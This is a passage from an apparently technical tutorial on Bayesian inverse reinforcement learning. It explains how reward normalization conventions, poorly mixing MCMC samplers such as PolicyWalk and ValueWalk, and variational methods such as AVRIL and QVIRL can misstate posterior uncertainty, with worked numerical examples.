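Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) developed in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* to learn Atari games from ranked recordings, fixes the reward's weight vector at unit length. The reward is a weighted sum of features from a neural network (64 in the Atari experiments). The likelihood applies the exponential formula for choosing the better of two clips to comparisons between recordings. At each step, the sampler adds Gaussian noise to the current weights, rescales the result to unit length and decides whether to accept it. These proposals are symmetric, so apart from a restriction on the sign of one return, the method gives every direction of the weight vector the same prior probability.

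Brown and colleagues give several reasons for the convention. Infinitely many rewards could match any set of demonstrations, and they cite earlier work that found strong regularization necessary for learning rewards with neural networks. A fixed scale also lets them compare policies across samples from the posterior.

Separation, the logistic regression problem from the section on scale, is another reason. The 12 recordings form 66 pairs, and their rankings contain no errors because they came from the true game scores. If some set of weights ranks every pair correctly, the posterior would be improper without a limit on the length of the weight vector or a suitable prior.

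The Atari analysis fixes β at 1. With unit-length weights, the log-odds that the model assigns to a comparison can't exceed the length of the difference between the two recordings' feature totals. If the network produced features twice as large, this limit would double, and the model could treat the rankings as more reliable even though neither the games nor the rankings had changed. In gridworld experiments, Brown and colleagues used β = 50 and drew the true weights from a bounded set, so they knew the scale was limited. Nobody knows the corresponding scale for features a network learned from Atari images.

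An earlier version of the method, described in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), divided the weights by the sum of their absolute values. In the hiking example, learning that w1 is at least 0.95 would then limit w2 to between −0.05 and 0.05, instead of between −0.31 and 0.31. Brown and Niekum point out that the scale of the true reward is unknown, so their results are most useful for comparing policies.

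The sign restriction in the 2020 version requires the lowest-ranked recording to have a non-negative return, to help the reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the reward. Brown and colleagues argue that this only shifts the returns, because rescaling the rewards or shifting them by a constant doesn't change the ranking likelihood. Adding the same amount to every return does leave the likelihood unchanged, but adding the same amount to every reward changes it when the recordings have different lengths. If one lasts 1,000 steps and the other 1,400, adding 0.01 to every reward raises their returns by 10 and 14, which at β = 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the longer recording by about 55. Rescaling also changes the likelihood when β is fixed. The restriction can therefore exclude rewards that fit the rankings differently from the ones that remain.

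Brown and colleagues normalized returns differently when they compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five neural networks. They subtracted each network's average predicted return for a weak policy, A, from all of that network's predictions. This removes most of the disagreement between networks about policy A and leaves mainly the variation between games. For a much better policy, D, the result still includes the networks' disagreement about how much better D is than A. In Beam Rider, the ensemble's 5th-percentile return was −119.5 for A and −304 for D. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the ensemble represented risk poorly, but using D as the baseline would have made D look safer.

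### What to report

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to report invariant quantities. The difference in return between two policies that begin in the same state doesn't change under shaping. In the two-room house with γ = 0.9, staying in the warm room forever has a return of 10 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2. Starting there and switching rooms at every step has a return of 0 under reward 1 and −10 under reward 2, so staying is better by 10 under both rewards. When the policy is known and the rewards have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, each of the two returns has a posterior standard deviation of 5, but their difference has a standard deviation of 0.

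If the scale is also unknown, analysts can report the probability that one policy is better than another, ratios such as the value of time, or a difference in return as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. One version of STARC measures the size of a reward by this same gap.

When readers need the individual rewards, the analyst should state the prior, the convention, and whether the convention was part of the prior or applied to the samples. For example, "coffee minus juice has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22, under independent Gaussian priors with variance 1 on all three drinks" is a complete statement. "Coffee has a reward of 0.5, with juice as the reference" leaves out the prior, so the standard deviation could be 1.22 or 0.71. The analyst should state the prior even for an invariant quantity if the demonstrator never had a choice that would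 reveal it.

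## How can a poorly mixing Markov chain misstate the uncertainty?

Analysts estimate the standard deviations and intervals of most reward posteriors from samples. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), moves step by step through the space of rewards and treats the rewards it visits as draws from the posterior. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A chain mixes poorly if it takes many steps to move through the whole distribution. If the analyst stops such a chain too early, the samples can make the posterior look narrower or wider than it is. This error is especially likely in directions that the demonstrations cannot identify, because the posterior is often much wider in those directions than in the others.

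### How PolicyWalk takes a step

Many MCMC methods follow the Metropolis rule. The algorithm proposes a reward R′ near the current reward R and moves to it with probability min(1, p(R′ | D) / p(R | D)). If R′ is half as probable as R, the chain moves half the time. When the chain doesn't move, it counts R again.

PolicyWalk, the sampler of Ramachandran and Amir, applies this rule on a grid of reward functions with spacing δ:

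1. Start from a random grid point and compute its optimal policy π.
2. Propose a neighbouring grid point at random, which raises or lowers the reward of one state by δ.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under the proposed reward. This is cheap, because the Q-values of a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards.
4. If some action now beats the one that π prescribes, update the policy with a few rounds of policy iteration (a standard planning algorithm), starting from π.
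5. Accept or reject the proposed reward by the Metropolis rule, then return to step 2.

Starting from the old policy saves time because a small change in reward usually changes the optimal policy only slightly, if at all. But each step changes one state's reward by a small amount, and moving in a direction the demonstrations cannot identify often requires changing many states' rewards together.

### A long, narrow posterior

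In the problem with one state and two actions, suppose β = 1 and the true difference d = r1 − r2 is 1. Each reward has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. After about 250 choices, the posterior is a long, narrow ridge on a graph of r1 against r2. Its standard deviation is 10 along the ridge, the direction in which both rewards rise together, and 0.1 across it.

A random walk needs steps of about 0.1 here, because most longer steps land off the ridge and are rejected. The steps have no consistent direction, so n accepted steps move the chain only about 0.1 × √n along the ridge. The chain needs on the order of (10/0.1)² = 10,000 accepted steps to cover 10 units and reach a nearly independent draw. After 1,000 accepted steps, it has moved about 3 units.

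Neal (2012) explains this square law in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* with a milder example, a ridge ten times as long as it is wide, where an independent draw takes about 100 accepted steps.

The table shows the typical standard deviation of the samples along the ridge, for the Gaussian prior and for a flat prior.

| Accepted steps | Gaussian prior (true value 10) | Flat prior (no true value) |
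|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 8.2 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.8 | 41 |

With the Gaussian prior, an analyst who stops after 1,000 steps would report about an eighth of the true uncertainty. The interval would also be in the wrong place, since its location depends mostly on where the chain started.

With the flat prior, the posterior is improper, and the chain drifts along an infinitely long ridge. The reported spread grows with the square root of the run length, so it reflects the length of the run rather than uncertainty about the reward. A short run looks the same under both priors, although the standard deviation is undefined for the flat prior's posterior and 10 for the other.

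More demonstrations make the mixing worse. With 25,000 choices, the ridge would be only 0.01 wide but just as long, so the chain would need about a million steps to produce an independent draw.

Neal found that a random walk with very long jumps worked about as well as a more sophisticated method on his two-dimensional ridge, although the chain accepted only 6% of the jumps. He warns that this works only when the distribution is narrow in a single direction. In an MDP with 100 states and 4 actions, demonstrations can make the distribution narrow in 300 directions, and a long random jump would almost certainly leave the ridge in at least one of them.

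### Separate peaks

A posterior can also have several peaks with almost no probability between them. Suppose a sensor on a bakery door records whether a person goes in, but not what they buy. The bakery sells only bread and cake, and the analyst knows that walking past has reward 0. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and we ignore discounting, the value of going in is the reward of whichever item they like better. If they go in 99.3% of the time, that reward is 5.

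If the rewards for bread and cake have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior has two peaks, one where bread is worth 5 and cake about 0, and one where the values are swapped. A chain with small steps can cross between them only by passing through rewards where both items are worth about 5. The density there is about 1/270,000 of the density at the peaks, so a chain of ordinary length would almost never cross.

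In the full posterior, the reward for bread has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. A chain that starts near the bread peak would instead give a mean of 5 with almost no uncertainty. Another chain might start near the cake peak and appear to give equally strong evidence that the person comes for the cake.

Ramachandran and Amir say that reward posteriors typically have several peaks, so they prefer the posterior mean to the single most probable reward. But estimating the mean requires a chain that visits all the peaks in the right proportions.

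The two peaks here are mirror images, because swapping the labels "bread" and "cake" changes neither the prior nor the likelihood. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?*, a post on a statistics blog, calls this problem aliasing. *Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter of the manual for the sampling program Stan, recommends drawing only conclusions that don't depend on the labels. For example, even a chain stuck at one peak correctly predicts how often the person will enter the bakery.

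### The 2007 theorem on rapid mixing

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that PolicyWalk mixes rapidly if the prior is uniform, every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, and Rmax is O(1/N), meaning at most a constant multiple of 1/N, where N is the number of states. PolicyWalk then comes within an error ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

Ramachandran and Amir's proof relies on a 1993 lemma by Applegate and Kannan about random walks on a cube. The lemma requires the log of the density to be nearly concave, which rules out deep valleys between peaks. If the log density departs from concavity by at most b, the bound on the number of steps contains the factor exp(2b). Ramachandran and Amir show that b is at most 2βN × Rmax/(1 − γ), assuming the number of observed choices is also N.

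Suppose β = 1, N = 100, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/N = 0.01. All Q-values lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so they differ by at most 0.2. With two actions per state, each action must have a probability between 45% and 55%. One demonstrated action can favour one reward over another by odds of at most exp(0.2), or about 1.22 to 1. The theorem thus applies when each choice carries very little information, so a few choices per state can't produce a narrow ridge.

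Even then, the guarantee has little practical value. In this example b = 20, so the bound contains a factor of exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The O-notation omits this factor because it doesn't grow with N. A real chain may mix much faster than this upper bound, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest compensating for the small bound by multiplying the mean reward by a constant afterwards. This preserves the mean reward's optimal policy but doesn't recover the posterior the analyst wanted. Sampling rewards between −0.01 and 0.01 with β = 1 and then multiplying them by 100 gives exactly the posterior for rewards between −1 and 1 with β = 0.01. The analyst has in effect assumed a demonstrator who chooses almost at random, which makes the posterior too vague about the part of the reward that the demonstrations identify.

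To compensate, the analyst could raise β to 100 while sampling in the small box. But b depends on the product of β and Rmax, so it would rise to 2,000, and exp(2b) would have more than 1,700 digits. With β = 1, a longer log of 10,000 observed choices would also give b = 2,000.

### Reading the diagnostics

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) lists the difficulty of judging convergence among the weaknesses of PolicyWalk. Analysts mostly judge convergence by two numbers, R-hat and the effective sample size. To compute R-hat, they run several chains from different starting points and compare the spread of all the samples together with the average spread within a chain. R-hat is close to 1 when the chains agree. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give as much information about a quantity as the correlated samples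 do.

*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) recommends using the samples only if R-hat is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is sufficiently large.

In the ridge example with the Gaussian prior, if the chains start at points spread across the posterior, R-hat for the position along the ridge would be about 7.8 after 1,000 accepted steps per chain and 2.6 after 10,000. After a million steps it would still be 1.02, and each chain would have an effective sample size of only about 25. With the flat prior and a common starting point, R-hat would stay near 1.7 however long the chains ran, because the spread within each chain and the spread between chains grow at the same rate.

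Both diagnostics apply to one quantity at a time, so the choice of quantity matters. Stan's *Sampling difficulties with problematic priors* has an example where the data depend on two parameters, λ1 and λ2, only through their sum. The data identify the sum but not the difference, the reverse of the two-action problem. The table shows the results for 100 data points.

| Prior on λ1 and λ2 | Quantity | R-hat | Effective sample size | Standard deviation |
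|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | λ1 | 5.2 | 2 | 2,700 |
| Flat | λ1 + λ2 | 1.0 | 2,966 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10 | λ1 | 1.0 | 638 | 7.1 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10 | λ1 + λ2 | 1.0 | 3,289 | 0.10 |

The first two rows correspond to a bad R-hat for the raw rewards and a good one for an invariant quantity, such as the difference in return between two policies. The chains give similar results for the identified part of the reward but have not explored the unidentified directions. The analyst can often still use the invariant quantities, but not the intervals for individual rewards.

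An exception occurs when the prior links the two parts. In the café example, the prior variances were 1 for coffee and 4 for tea. If a chain gets stuck where the sum of the rewards is 3, it samples the difference d as if d had a prior mean of −1.8 instead of 0. This hardly matters after hundreds of choices, but after ten it could noticeably shift the estimate of d.

Disagreement about the difference d is easier to miss. Suppose two chains move freely along the ridge, but d averages 1.0 in one and 1.5 in the other. R-hat would be 1.0003 for r1, which has a standard deviation of about 7, and about 2.7 for d, which has a standard deviation of 0.14. An analyst who checked only the raw rewards would approve the samples, because the wide spread from the prior hides the chains' disagreement about d, the one thing that the demonstrations can identify.

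If R-hat is good for both kinds of quantity, the chains have produced similar samples, but they may all have missed the same region. In the bakery example, four chains with random starting points would all begin near the same peak one time in eight.

Researchers don't always check this much. Brown and Niekum ran a chain for 100,000 steps for an Atari game and judged its mixing from plots of three randomly chosen weights out of 65. The plots looked good, but they can't rule out slow movement in the other weights or in combinations of weights.

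### Chains on improper posteriors

Gibbs sampling, another common MCMC method, redraws one parameter at a time from its distribution given all the others. Hobert and Casella show in *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling* that its output can look normal even when the posterior is improper. They simulated a standard statistical model with seven groups of five measurements, using a prior known to give an improper posterior. They ran the chain for 15,000 iterations so that any problems could appear, but none did. Histograms of the next 1,000 samples looked perfectly reasonable, even though the distribution they appeared to describe doesn't exist.

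When Hobert and Casella started one of the variances at 10⁻⁵⁰ instead, it had fallen to about 10⁻¹²² after 20,000 iterations but was back in the normal range after a million. They point out that convergence diagnostics assume the chain will converge and test only whether it has yet. They recommend proving that the posterior is proper before sampling, or using proper priors.

*Identifiability, Improper Priors and Gibbs Sampling for Generalized Linear Models* (Gelfand and Sahu, 1999) shows that a Gibbs sampler run on an improper posterior can sometimes still give meaningful inferences about certain unknowns.

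In the two-action problem with a flat prior, when the sampler redraws r1 with r2 fixed, the density of the new r1 depends only on the difference d = r1 − r2. Redrawing either reward therefore gives an independent, correct draw of d from its posterior, while r1 and r2 drift together in a random walk. With 250 observed choices, r1 would move by about 0.2 in each round of updates and by about 20 over 10,000 rounds.

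This works only because d has a proper posterior. If the demonstrator had made no mistakes, d's posterior would be improper, and the sampler's output would be meaningless for every quantity.

### Checking against the conditional prior

Demonstrations can't change the distribution of the unidentified part φ given the identified part θ, so correct samples should have the same conditional distribution as the prior. Analysts using Bayesian IRL can therefore check a chain's samples against a distribution they know in advance, which most statistical models don't allow.

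To run the test, the analyst takes the value of θ from each posterior sample, draws a new φ from the conditional prior p(φ | θ), and compares the new pairs with the original ones. Apart from sampling noise, the two sets should have the same distribution. Three cases are simpler still:

- With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance on two rewards, the sum should keep its prior mean and standard deviation. In the ridge example, a chain with a standard deviation of 1.3 along the ridge fails at once, because the correct value is 10.
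- With a uniform prior between −1 and 1 on each reward, the sum divided by 2 − |d| should be uniform between −1 and 1.
- In the 3 × 3 grid from the ValueWalk experiments, with γ = 0.9, the analyst can multiply the goal's reward by 10, add the other eight rewards and divide the total by 10.4. The result should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, as it does under the prior. With 1,000 independent samples, the estimated standard deviation should usually fall between 9.6 and 10.4.

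The test can also reveal a faulty likelihood. For example, if the analyst has dropped the denominator from the Boltzmann formula, the average reward drifts away from its prior mean even when the chain mixes perfectly. However, passing the test doesn't show that the identified part is right, because a program that ignored the demonstrations and sampled from the prior would also pass.

With Gaussian priors, the sampler in the same Stan example gives λ1 the standard deviation it should have once the sum is known, which is 10/√2, or about 7.1.

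### Moving faster along the ridge

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids the random walk. It treats the current reward as a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior density is high. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, uses the slope of the surface to follow its path in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint. The ball tends to keep moving in the same direction along the ridge, so the distance it covers in n steps grows with n instead of √n. In the ridge example, an independent draw would take on the order of 100 small steps instead of 10,000.

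Neal compared the two methods on a 100-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. For the same computing time, HMC's errors in the estimated means were about ten times smaller for most variables.

HMC also makes an improper posterior easier to notice. Stan uses a variant that ends each trajectory when it starts to turn back, which never happens on an endless ridge. The sampler took about 1,400 small steps per sample with the flat prior, about 150 with the Gaussian priors, and 3 for a model that replaces λ1 and λ2 with a single parameter. The slow sampling and the R-hat of 5.2 are signs of a problem. However, HMC still rarely moves between separate peaks, because a trajectory seldom has enough energy to cross the barrier between them.

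### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

ValueWalk, the sampler by Bajgar and colleagues, combines HMC with a cheaper way to evaluate each proposal. Instead of proposing a reward and solving for its optimal Q-values, it proposes the Q-values and computes the reward that would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′), where the sum is over next states s′ and the maximum is over actions a′.

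Computing the reward from the Q-values takes one pass through the transition probabilities and no planning. The algorithm then multiplies the reward's prior density by a correction factor for the change of variables and by the likelihood of the demonstrations, which it computes directly from the Q-values. It accepts or rejects the Q-values and the reward together. If rewards depend only on the state, the algorithm samples one value per state instead of Q-values.

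Bajgar and colleagues measured the computing time per effective sample on three gridworlds. They included a version of PolicyWalk with HMC to separate the benefits of the two changes.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with HMC | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, HMC made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and sampling values instead of rewards, as ValueWalk does, made it another 24 times faster. At these rates, 1,000 effective samples would take about 68 hours with PolicyWalk without HMC and 13 minutes with ValueWalk.

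On the smallest grid, both HMC samplers reached an R-hat of at most 1.01 for every state's reward. The PolicyWalk and ValueWalk samples also matched there, which is stronger evidence of convergence than R-hat alone because the two algorithms move through different spaces. Both could still share a mistake in the model.

Sampling state values instead of rewards takes less computation at each step of the chain but can lengthen the posterior's ridge. In the two-room house with a prior standard deviation of 1, the posterior over rewards has a standard deviation of 1 in every shaping direction. When the coordinates are state values, the standard deviation in the longest direction is 7 at γ = 0.9 and 71 at γ = 0.99, because a small change in every reward adds up over many time steps.

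Analysts can compensate by giving HMC an estimate of the posterior covariances, which Neal shows is equivalent to rescaling the variables. In their larger control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, Bajgar and colleagues automatically tuned the step size but not the covariance estimate. Those runs took 2 to 19 hours.

### Priors and reparameterization

A proper prior guarantees a proper posterior, but it doesn't guarantee that the sampler will be fast. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, report an argument by Kass and colleagues that unidentified parameters cause no problem for MCMC as long as the posterior is proper. This is true of the distribution the chain eventually reaches, but the chain may take a long time to reach it. Stan's documentation warns that an overly vague prior solves the problem only in theory and that sampling remains difficult.

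In the ridge example, raising the prior standard deviation from 10 to 100 increases the number of steps per independent draw from about 10,000 to about a million, and lowering it from 10 to 1 reduces the number to about 100. Making the prior ten times narrower therefore speeds up sampling, but it also makes the reported uncertainty along the ridge ten times smaller, whatever the demonstrator does. San Martín and González attribute a similar warning to Gelfand and Sahu, that nearly improper priors give badly behaved posteriors while very informative ones dominate the results.

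Reparameterization can speed up the sampler without changing the prior. In the two-action problem, the analyst can sample the sum and difference of r1 and r2 instead of r1 and r2 themselves, and divide each by its approximate posterior standard deviation. This turns the ridge into a round distribution, which even a random walk explores quickly.

If the conditional prior p(φ | θ) is easy to draw from, the analyst can run the chain on θ alone and then draw φ from p(φ | θ) for each sample, so the chain doesn't need to explore the unidentified directions. In the café example with variances 1 and 4, the analyst samples the difference d and then draws the sum from a Gaussian with mean −0.6d and variance 3.2. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator with known λ and independent Gaussian priors on the rewards, the analyst can sample policies and then draw the state values from the exact Gaussian given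 earlier. The chain over policies has to use the prior on policies that the reward prior implies, because a more convenient one would change the posterior.

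## How do variational approximations misstate the uncertainty?

Bajgar and colleagues reported in 2024 that AVRIL, a variational method, took 1 to 5 minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk up to 19 hours. Variational inference is fast because it replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member q that is closest to the exact posterior. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over draws from q, where p is the posterior density.

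The analyst can't compute this divergence directly, because p contains the unknown constant p(D). But the divergence equals log p(D) minus a quantity known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO), so maximising the ELBO minimises the divergence:

ELBO = E[log p(D | R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)), with the average taken over rewards R drawn from q.

The first term is high when the rewards with high probability under q explain the demonstrations. The second keeps q close to the prior. Moving or stretching q along an unidentified direction doesn't change the first term, so only the prior matters there. A flexible enough family would therefore get these directions exactly right. Errors come from restricting the family, most commonly by treating all the components of the reward as independent.

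### A tilted posterior

In the problem with one state and two actions, the posterior is a ridge with a standard deviation of 10 in the direction where r1 and r2 rise together and 0.1 in the perpendicular direction. Margossian and Saul (2023) prove in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that the best independent Gaussian approximation has the correct mean, but gives each component a variance of 1 divided by its diagonal entry in the exact posterior's precision matrix.

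The precision is 1/10² = 0.01 along the ridge and 1/0.1² = 100 across it. Because the ridge lies at 45 degrees, each reward's diagonal entry in the precision matrix is the average of the two, 50.005. The fitted variance is 1/50.005, or about 0.02, so the fitted standard deviation is 0.14. The exact variance is the average of 100 and 0.01, so the exact standard deviation is 7.07. The fit therefore understates the standard deviation of each reward by a factor of 50.

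The KL divergence becomes very large if q puts probability where the exact posterior has almost none. A distribution that treats r1 and r2 as independent and gives each the correct spread would put nearly all its draws off the ridge, so the best fit is a small round distribution that stays within the ridge's width.

With 25,000 choices instead of 250, the ridge would be 0.01 wide, and the fitted standard deviation would fall to 0.014 while the exact one stayed at 7.07. The reported uncertainty shrinks like ordinary sampling error, although the extra choices add almost no information about either reward on its own. Raising the prior standard deviation from 10 to 100 would leave the fit practically unchanged, so an analyst testing sensitivity to the prior would wrongly conclude that the prior didn't matter.

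Using a different measure of closeness changes which aspect of the uncertainty the approximation gets wrong. In *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove that when the components of the exact distribution are correlated, an approximation that treats them as independent can match at most one of three quantities: the variances, the diagonal precisions, or the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the distribution's volume. The table shows the standard deviations for the ridge.

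| What the fit matches | r1 | r1 + r2 | r1 − r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (exact posterior) | 7.07 | 14.1 | 0.14 |
| Diagonal precisions (the usual method) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Determinant | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Variances | 7.07 | 10 | 10 |

The last row gives accurate intervals for r1 and r2 but not for their difference, which is all that the demonstrations identified. An independent fit to the sum and difference, instead of to r1 and r2, would have no error here.

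A variational fit that treats state values as independent also understates their uncertainty, because the values are positively correlated. In the two-room house, with the policy known exactly, the precision matrix for the two values had 1.82 on its diagonal, so an independent fit would give each value a standard deviation of 0.74 instead of 5.0.

These results hold exactly for Gaussian posteriors. On other posteriors, Margossian and Saul found that fits assuming independent components still understated the variances on average, though not for every component.

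### AVRIL and its single Q-function

Chan and van der Schaar introduced AVRIL in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for problems such as intensive care, where the analyst has only a log of treatments and can't experiment. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward at each state. To evaluate the ELBO properly, the method would have to draw rewards from this distribution and solve the planning problem for each draw. AVRIL avoids this by training a second network that holds one estimate of the Q-function. For each recorded step from s to s′, with actions a and a′, it maximises

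log π(a | s; Q) − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)) + λ log q( Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) ).

The first term is the Boltzmann log-probability of the recorded action under the estimated Q-function. It doesn't involve the reward distribution q, which is inconsistent with the ELBO, as *X-KD* (2026), a paper on training small language models to imitate larger ones, also points out. The third term links q to the Q-function. The expression inside its outer brackets is the reward that the Q-function implies for that step, and the penalty weight λ sets how strongly q must favour that reward. Chan and van der Schaar call learning a single Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards "theoretically suspect", since each reward has its own Q-function.

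AVRIL's single Q-function removes the uncertainty that shaping should leave. The Q-values and transition probabilities together determine the reward, so all the spread in an exact reward posterior corresponds to spread in the Q-values. Shaping shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, which doesn't affect any choice, but AVRIL fixes each shift at one value. Chan and van der Schaar note that the outputs of a network trained only to predict actions could shift freely, and that AVRIL's extra terms fix them. They also show that with a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term pulls the implied rewards towards zero. AVRIL therefore selects a small reward from those that differ only by shaping, much as a normalization convention would.

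The spread that AVRIL does report has another origin. Suppose the reward at one step has prior variance τ², and its fitted mean equals the reward implied by the Q-function. The terms of the objective that depend on the fitted standard deviation s are

(1 − λ) log s − s²/(2τ²),

which is largest when s² = (1 − λ)τ². Neither the demonstrations nor the environment appears in this formula. As λ approaches 0 the fit returns the prior variance, and as λ approaches 1 the variance falls to zero.

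Experiments show the same pattern over an even narrower range of λ. In a 2026 paper on Q-based variational inference, Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL on the 3 × 3 grid, where the prior standard deviation was 66 and most exact posterior standard deviations were above 40. At λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. At λ = 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine cells, and at λ = 0.5 it was below 0.001 in eight. The collapse may come this early because rewards on this grid depend only on the state. If the λ term counts once for each of the five actions and the KL term only once per state, the formula becomes s² = (1 − 5λ)τ², which reaches zero at λ = 0.2. Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing λ.

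### What AVRIL reported on small grids

On their own small grid, Chan and van der Schaar found that AVRIL's standard deviations were lowest where the demonstrator went most often. They interpreted the higher ones elsewhere as uncertainty from a lack of demonstrations. But frequent visits to a state don't identify its reward, as the goal on the ValueWalk paper's 3 × 3 grid showed.

Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL on that grid in 2024. For some cells, its posterior was about a quarter as wide as the sampled one, and it assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of the goal (10) and the unsafe cell (−30). They attribute the narrowness to AVRIL's use of a single Q-function.

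AVRIL's objective adds up terms only for recorded steps, so it did not lower its reward estimate for the unsafe cell that the demonstrator never entered. A modified version given the grid's layout fixed this problem but was still restricted to Gaussians, which can't represent the long tail of very low rewards that the sampler found for that cell.

In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues tried AVRIL for choosing which demonstrations to request next, and found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for the purpose.

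### Keeping the shifts uncertain

QVIRL, the 2026 method by Bajgar and colleagues, puts the variational distribution on the Q-values instead of the rewards. For each state-action pair, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation σ and a short list of numbers, the embedding e. The covariance between two Q-values is

σ₁ σ₂ k(e₁, e₂),

where the kernel k is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Two Q-values with nearly identical embeddings can each be very uncertain while the difference between them is almost known. Constant shifts can therefore stay uncertain.

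Suppose two Q-values on the ridge each have a standard deviation of 7.07 and their means differ by 1, with β = 1. If their correlation is 0.9998, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14, and QVIRL's formula gives the better action a choice probability of 73%. If they are uncorrelated, the difference has a standard deviation of 10 and the probability falls to 54%. An uncorrelated model could only match a demonstrator who chooses the better action 73% of the time by shrinking both standard deviations, which would remove the uncertainty about the Q-values' overall level.

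The correlations matter again when QVIRL converts Q-values into rewards. With γ = 0.9, if a Q-value and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 5 and are perfectly correlated, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. If they are independent, the reward's standard deviation is 6.7, and the KL term would shrink the Q-values until the implied rewards were plausible under the prior.

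QVIRL approximates the value of the next state with a Gaussian of roughly the right mean and variance, although that value is a maximum over Gaussian Q-values and so isn't Gaussian. Its kernel can't produce negative correlations. Its objective also averages the choice probability over Q-values before taking the logarithm, whereas the ELBO averages the logarithm. Averaging first reduces the penalty for including rewards that fit badly, so it favours a somewhat wider fit.

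### The test on 100 random grids

Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random 8 × 8 grids. The demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with β = 2. It could stay in place or move in four directions, and a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time. Each method received five demonstrations of length 5 and the correct β. For reference, the researchers drew 5,000 samples from each exact posterior with ValueWalk. They gave AVRIL an advantage by choosing the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten other grids.

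| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% credible interval | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from the sampled reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from the sampler's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

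The fourth row is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The last row is a total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1.

AVRIL's 90% intervals missed almost half of the true rewards. Width alone would explain this if the intervals were about 43% as wide as they should be, but AVRIL's means were also too close to the prior mean. QVIRL's coverage was as good as the sampler's, but its predictions of the demonstrator's policy were only slightly closer to the sampler's than AVRIL's were. A method can have the right coverage across many grids and still differ from the exact posterior on each one.

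Coverage is also an easy test in this experiment, because the prior was the same Gaussian that generated the rewards, with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would have covered 90% of the true rewards, with an average log density of about −2.52 per cell, only slightly worse than the sampler's −2.43. Five short demonstrations provide little information about most individual rewards on a 64-cell grid. AVRIL scored worse on both measures than the prior would have.

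The results therefore support QVIRL as an approximation to the posterior under the assumed prior. If the true rewards had a standard deviation of 6 and the analyst still assumed 3, the 90% interval for a cell about which the demonstrations give no information would contain the true reward only 59% of the time, even with perfect sampling.

Bajgar and colleagues did not compare QVIRL with sampled posteriors on the larger tasks, which include the simulated spacecraft and two Atari games. On these tasks, QVIRL multiplies the KL term by an adjustable weight because it evaluates the term only on batches of states. In principle, this weight affects only the identified part of the reward, because where the likelihood is flat, the best fit is the conditional prior whatever the weight.

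### Bayesian IRL on language models

Language models have too many possible states for the samplers, so researchers use variational methods. In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2024) apply AVRIL's objective to text, treating each new token (a word or part of one) as an action. They criticise standard methods for modelling only the difference in reward between a better and a worse answer, and aim to model the true reward of each one. But demonstrations identify only differences between the available tokens, up to shaping. One version of their method also computes the Q-values as log-probabilities, which makes the smoothed maximum 0 in every state and so fixes the level of the reward before any data arrive.

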